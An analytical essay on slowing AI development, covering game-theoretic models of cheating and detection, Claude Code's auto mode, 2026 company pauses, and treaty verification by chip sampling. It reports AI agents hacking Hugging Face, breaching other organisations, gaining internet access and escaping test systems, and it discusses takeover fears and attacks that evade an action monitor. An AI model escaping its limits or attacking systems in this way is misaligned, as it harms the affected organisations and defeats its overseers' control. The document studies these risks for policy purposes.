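The leader has 12 months to detect a secret advance and restart its own programme. But both countries keep adding computers during the pause, which would let a cheating follower catch up faster. After a year of pausing, the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7 months. A detection lag that was harmless when the agreement was signed can therefore be long enough to break it later, even if neither side has cheated.

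Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. As the window for timely detection shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance that high, and monitoring costs more. After 18.9 months, it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and at double the cost it fails from the start.

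These dates depend on payoffs that Gan invented for illustration. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which another government might find intolerable if that success were catastrophic for it. Gan also treats a follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader, though in the same simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only that final stage matters, the leader has much more time to react.

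### What happens when the assumptions change

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the hazard and agree on it. Real developers disagree widely about it. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.4 will race even if its rival believes the hazard is 0.8 and can see everything the firm does. Better evidence about the danger might change the firm's decision, though better monitoring would not.

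The disaster also has to hurt the firms, because harm to bystanders alone doesn't reduce their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm that also cared about bystanders would pace more readily.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. If firms that slowed down moved staff into safety research and raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.7, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, making pacing easier. If safety researchers need the newest models, as some advocates of racing argue, slowing down could reduce *g* to 0.3 and raise the cutoffs to 0.7 and 1.4, so a hazard of 0.6 would be too low to sustain pacing.

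A third firm outside the agreement would also weaken it. In these models, the hazard depends on the most advanced firm, so the two firms that slowed down would face almost the same hazard as before and earn lower profits.

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If the danger persists at the level already reached, stopping protects a firm only from the increase that further development would have caused. A danger that is high but doesn't grow with further development therefore can't stop a race. It can even prolong one, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

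Finally, these models assume that reports of cheating are never false. Under a grim trigger, a mistaken report does as much damage as a real violation, because either one starts a permanent race. Rivals could check a report before reacting, but checking adds to the lag.

### Where the decision itself is delayed

The time a rival spends checking for cheating delays its response. A government with 12 months to respond to a secret AI project can spend a month checking, but leaders warned of incoming missiles have only minutes.

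The same comparison of gains and losses applies when rivals agree to delay their own decisions, but a secret violation brings different benefits. A developer that races in secret gets further ahead every month, while an army that secretly removes human approval from its weapons gains nothing until it fights. After the first battle, the enemy may suspect the violation and can switch off its own approval step within minutes. The cheater's advantage may therefore last only one battle, unless that battle decides the war.

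The threat of a later race deters cheating only if the victim can still take part in one. Nuclear forces that are off alert are an extreme case. A grim trigger might not deter a country from secretly putting its missiles back on alert and striking first if its rival lacks a secure second strike.

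## What happened when AI developers slowed down

AI companies have made some of their products wait for a person's approval before acting, and in the second half of 2026 several companies also put off training or releasing new models.

### Asking before each action

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an *agent*, a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as writing and running software. By default, it used to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention.

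Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62 percent of users have bypassed the requests or told the program to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the program approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom.

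Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 people to join a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

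Anthropic also ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a second program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The table is calculated from auto mode's results.

| 1,053 dangerous commands | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

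Auto mode alone stopped 89.0 percent of the commands. Also requiring the tester's approval would have raised that to 89.6 percent. Under the break-even rule, a delay that catches so few extra errors is hard to justify even if no rival is faster.

These are Anthropic's own figures for a product it sells, and the testers, whose own files were not at risk, might have read less carefully than people protecting their own work. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and an AI model judged the harm. Even after Anthropic strengthened auto mode, it missed 7 percent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed against it, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes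 themselves.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

Fewer interruptions probably help users get more done. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more finished pieces of code for review, though the most productive programmers may also have been the most eager to switch. OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, also has an automatic review mode. But none of these figures shows customers leaving a product because of too many questions. They could turn the questions off without leaving, and many did. Anthropic dropped a delay that its customers were already avoiding, and they might have avoided it even without a rival product.

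People still use a pause when they have something to judge. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, although many of those rejections will reflect taste rather than danger. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches to manual approval when the work affects other teams. Reviewing one plan also takes much less time than reviewing a hundred commands.

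### A promise dropped and six delays

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its safety policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Competition therefore ended the pledge before Anthropic had ever acted on it. Anthropic and OpenAI still held back some of their work later that year.

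The table draws on company statements and on Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

| Company and date (2026) | What it held back | Reason | What continued | Length |
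|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some training of new models | Its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest runs |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Riskier training tasks and outside hacking tests | Security review after its models breached other organisations | Lower-risk training | Several weeks for the training tasks |
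| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model gained limited internet access | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Sales of earlier models | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, until January |
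| Anthropic, by 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Safeguards needed time to catch up | Sales of earlier models | Still in force on 30 November |

Meta also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to remarks by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that ETV Bharat reported in September.

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. This is good evidence that developers can catch errors during even a short delay, though OpenAI might have found the same flaws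 without stopping.

Anthropic describes its November training delay as purely precautionary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial". He says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

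The loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continues its smaller research projects. But it has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If they stay in those jobs, the loss will last beyond January. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by then.

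### Fourteen days between generations

Anthropic also adopted a recurring delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. The delay doesn't apply to safety research. It is meant to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

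Anthropic loses less than 14 days of progress because its researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them *k* times as fast, a wait of *W* days sets them back *W* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 | 8 |
| 2 times | 7 | 45 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 81 |

The wait slows research only a little while models do little of it, and more as they take over the work. A 14-day wait before each new model starts building its successor also limits development to 26 generations a year, however quickly the models work, and a 90-day wait limits it to four. How well this limit works depends on who decides whether a model "advances the frontier", since a company could describe a series of large improvements as minor updates.

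Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own rule sets 14. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. This is plausible, since a company can wait much longer without falling behind if its competitors must wait too. Amodei has called the 14-day rule experimental and said the wait may get longer.

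### Looking for lost ground

The companies say that slowing down hurt them. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and later said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei has also described Anthropic's delays as costly. Companies that want credit for caution have a reason to emphasize what they lost, but delayed research is a real loss even if outsiders can't measure it.

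The pause in training doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI's sales. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest training runs. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Even if both figures are right, customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained, so a pause would affect sales only if it delayed the next model.

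Anthropic's share price is no better a guide. The company went public on 19 November, and its value fell from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. The shares had already dropped below their initial price in the week before Amodei announced the training delay, during a wider fall in AI stocks.

Google is the rival most likely to have gained from OpenAI's September pause. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on one index of coding ability. But developers train models well before they release them, so Google had probably started on these before the pause. The releases show how quickly rivals can move, but not that the pause let Google get ahead.

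OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta delayed different parts of their work at around the same time, so none of them paused while all the others continued. An 11-day pause is also too short to distinguish from ordinary variation in release dates. A better test would need one developer to stop all its advanced training for several months while its rivals continued, and none of these companies did that.

The pauses also provide little evidence on whether one firm's caution slows its rivals, which the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own call for limits within hours of Amodei's announcement. They proposed shared standards, but that doesn't show that OpenAI slowed its training in response. Several of the earlier pauses followed security incidents, which could have made each company cautious regardless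 of what the others did.

### Asking rivals to slow down together

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies asked the industry in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to prepare for a possible slowdown. The Hugging Face attack then made many people more alarmed, thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of studying models could greatly reduce the danger. He also worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the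 internet.

His plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part alone. Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

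In October, Anthropic agreed to have the nonprofit METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Outside evaluation could make a later agreement to slow down easier to keep, though it does not slow anyone down by itself. Companies have less to gain from cheating if others would soon find out, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, concerns how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes these thresholds as steps up. Each delay would have no fixed length and would last until the safeguards were ready.

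OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own progress on this measure. It says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Publishing perplexity scores would reduce uncertainty about companies' capabilities, but the scores don't measure their precautions. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is close can also lead a team to take fewer precautions.

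### The competition-law obstacle

If two companies agree to hold back a product, their customers lose some of the benefit of competition. Competition law restricts such agreements because companies often use them to keep prices high. The Justice Department, for example, accused US airlines of doing this by matching one another's fares. An agreement to delay dangerous AI could still lead to a lawsuit, even if its purpose were much better.

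Lawfare argues that real and perceived legal risks discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a joint pause. It quotes a leading developer that expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is an assurance game, but the legal risks make it hard for the company to get that assurance by negotiating a timetable with its rivals.

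It is safer for a company to choose a delay by itself and announce it than to agree on one with competitors. A company can also ask regulators what kinds of cooperation they would allow, as Anthropic has done. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. By November he wanted Congress to set the rules, arguing that only a law could make everyone comply. If the law required a delay, companies would not need to agree on one privately.

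### Who would benefit from a speed limit

Some critics think Amodei wants rules that would protect Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* points to his financial interest in the AI race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for large developers would let firms with many lawyers keep newcomers out, and that Amodei has given too little thought to controlling the regulators.

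The charge is stronger against some of the proposals than others. Audits and risk assessments cost money whatever a developer's size, so they could deter a new company from building an advanced model. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, would shrink the leader's advantage, because companies further behind could keep working while the leader waited. But if every developer had to wait equally, the rule could help preserve the existing order.

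Others think Anthropic has slowed down too little. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to improve their safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leader has more influence over how others behave.

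In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A waiting period that bound only American companies would raise a milder form of the same problem. In the example above, a 90-day wait sets a developer back 45 days if each new model doubles the speed of research. After four generations, these delays would use up a six-month lead over Chinese developers, unless the Chinese developers also slowed down or fell behind because they had less American work to copy.

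## Agreements between states to slow decisions

Slowing American and Chinese AI developers together would take an agreement between their governments, and no court could force either government to keep it.

### What a treaty on delay has to do

A treaty has to define the delay clearly enough that people can tell when someone has broken it. "At least ten minutes between a computer's proposal and the strike" is clear in this way, but "appropriate human control" isn't. Each side also needs some way to see whether the other is complying. And a side that discovers cheating must still have time to respond, which requires that

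detection lag + time to check the report + time to respond < time the cheater needs for a decisive gain.

Nuclear treaties met these conditions by counting objects that are large, slow to build and hard to hide. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. A few hidden missiles would have added little to forces of that size, so discovering them late would have done little harm. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

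A pause in software is much harder to check. A programmer can change a weapon's waiting time from ten minutes to zero without changing how the weapon looks. Inspectors could compare its program with an approved copy, but few governments would let a rival read the code in their missiles, and a crew could load another version once the inspectors had left. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the broader point that AI is difficult to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

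A battle might reveal the violation after the fact. If drones struck 1,000 separate targets in one minute, nobody could believe that people had studied each one for ten seconds unless at least 167 reviewers were working at once.

### Pledges of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have joined neither statement.

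The 2024 statement does not provide for inspections, but it may not need them. A president who let a machine launch nuclear missiles would give up the power to decide whether to start a war, so most leaders have a reason to keep control whatever their rivals do. The promise is therefore easy to keep, but it also changes little.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, because automated retaliation might appeal to a state that is falling behind its rivals. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, as a precedent, although in Hoffman's account officers still made the final decision.

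The nuclear pledge also sets no minimum time for the decision. A president could comply by approving an option within seconds, even if a computer had interpreted the warnings and used them to select that option.

Xi and President Donald Trump reportedly extended the idea to other military decisions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the understanding on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from him, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

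Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the US government has not explained whether a commander must confirm each strike or only approve the whole operation. If approving the operation is enough, a general could do so in the morning and let computers choose every target that afternoon.

The understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI did not appear in any written statement after their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). China's account is also more general. Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), but Centrum.cz found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign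 ministry's summary. Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. That could happen without breaking the Shenzhen understanding, since a person would still be involved.

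### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

Its draft covers weapons that can select and attack a target without a person intervening. It would require human judgement and control suited to the circumstances, for example by limiting what kinds of target a weapon can attack, and where and for how long it can operate. These limits would not make a weapon wait before each shot, so a ship's last-resort gun could still fire automatically. Their effect would depend largely on who decides what suits the circumstances.

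The major military powers disagree about how far to restrict autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy issued in 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. China has supported banning only a narrow class of weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after launch. India considers a binding treaty premature.

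The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any of these countries can block a result. At the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it. The United States voted against a similar resolution a year later.

The countries in the majority could write their own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A treaty like this is close to a unilateral restraint for a country that borders a powerful non-member. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, although none of them had been attacked.

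### Finding a secret training run

Limits on AI development are easier to check than limits on a weapon's software, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips use a lot of power, and only a few companies can make them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that governments track the chips from the factory and have each one occasionally save a record of the model it is training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips to see whether anyone had used them for a banned training run.

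Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them to train a banned model. If inspectors examine 20 chips at random each week, they have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of picking at least one used in the secret run. Over four weeks, the chance rises to 98 percent. This assumes that nobody can falsify the records and that inspectors can recognise a banned run. The second assumption is doubtful because some training consists largely of having a model attempt problems, which looks much like ordinary use.

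Sampling will not find the 5,000 chips if the country never declared them. Inspectors would then have to find the building that houses them, using satellite images, electricity records, intelligence or informants. The table shows how long they would have before a hidden run finished. It assumes a run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold for California's 2025 law on advanced AI. It also assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

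| Hidden chips | Power | Length of the run | Length if better methods cut the work by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 7.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 5,000 | 7 MW | 19 months | 6 months |
| 20,000 | 28 MW | 145 days | 48 days |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | 10 days |

If the other side needs six months to restart its own programme, inspectors have about 13 months to find the site with 5,000 chips. Once a run starts at the site with 20,000 chips, they can't find it in time, because the run takes less than six months. However, the larger site draws 28 megawatts, which makes it harder to hide, and the country would need many months to build it and collect the chips, so inspectors might notice it before the run starts.

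The last column shows how an agreement could weaken over time. Once better methods cut the work by two-thirds, inspectors would have less than two weeks to find the site with 5,000 chips. Negotiators could lower the limit on training runs every year, but inspectors would then have to watch many more ordinary data centres.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Inspectors enforcing an agreement to slow AI would face the same problem, so they would need customer records as well as a list of data centres.

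Those export restrictions also make a shared register of chips harder to negotiate. If China disclosed where all its advanced chips were, American officials could look for any that had reached the country illegally. China would probably want protection from penalties before it opened its data centres, but granting it would weaken the restrictions the United States relies on to stay ahead.

### Hotlines and warnings

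States can also give each other more time to think without slowing any weapon or technology. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. Since 1988 an agreement has also required them to announce tests of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, so that radar crews don't mistake a test for an attack.

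These channels don't slow either side down, so neither has much to gain by cheating. They can still fail. Norway's notice about its 1995 research rocket never reached the Russian radar crews, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and build a similar channel for reporting AI incidents. Their officials had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called those exchanges candid and constructive, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes them as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

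ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They match closely, except that the United States refers to "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November", while China refers to AI and promises it "in November". The difference in terms could matter if officials later have to decide which systems the channel covers.

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might suspect an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could persuade them to wait for more evidence. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said such warnings would require each government first to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments then to agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson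 of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

An AI company may not know what its agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its technical report. A hotline can shorten the time between a discovery and a warning, but in this case most of the delay came before the discovery. Faster detection inside AI companies would therefore speed up warnings more than a faster connection between governments would.

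According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent told an audience in November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the second exchange had not yet taken place and public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

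Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Trump then announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would contain or give a date, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders are likely to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for a declaration that promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. It set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

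### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that a government would be foolish to slow down in return for a promise it can't check. They are right about a pause built into a weapon's software, because other states can't see it and a state that cheated could gain an advantage within a single battle. The objection is weaker for large AI training runs, which inspectors have some chance of finding in time. It matters least for nuclear launch decisions, because most leaders would keep control of those even without a treaty.

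Rivals may also have unequal reasons to slow down. According to AP, China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the gap. In AI the United States is ahead, and Bessent calls that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

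Negotiators could offer unequal terms, such as a common ceiling on capability that stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up. The leader would accept this only if it feared an accident more than losing its lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, mutual restraint is easier when states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, and confidence that it is possible encourages them to race. On that reasoning, governments may find it harder to agree the closer they think they are to building it.

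Other sceptics expect rivals to keep racing. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it does not apply to a treaty that also binds Alibaba. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American push to get there first could prompt China to start racing.

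A treaty between two governments is enough only while no third country can build the same systems. Roussel and colleagues justify modelling just two states by pointing out how few places have the necessary computers and experts. That could change if better methods let a country train a dangerous model on a few thousand chips. The United States and China would then have to bring in the newcomers or lower the limit together. Otherwise, the two would be delaying while countries outside the treaty remained free to proceed.
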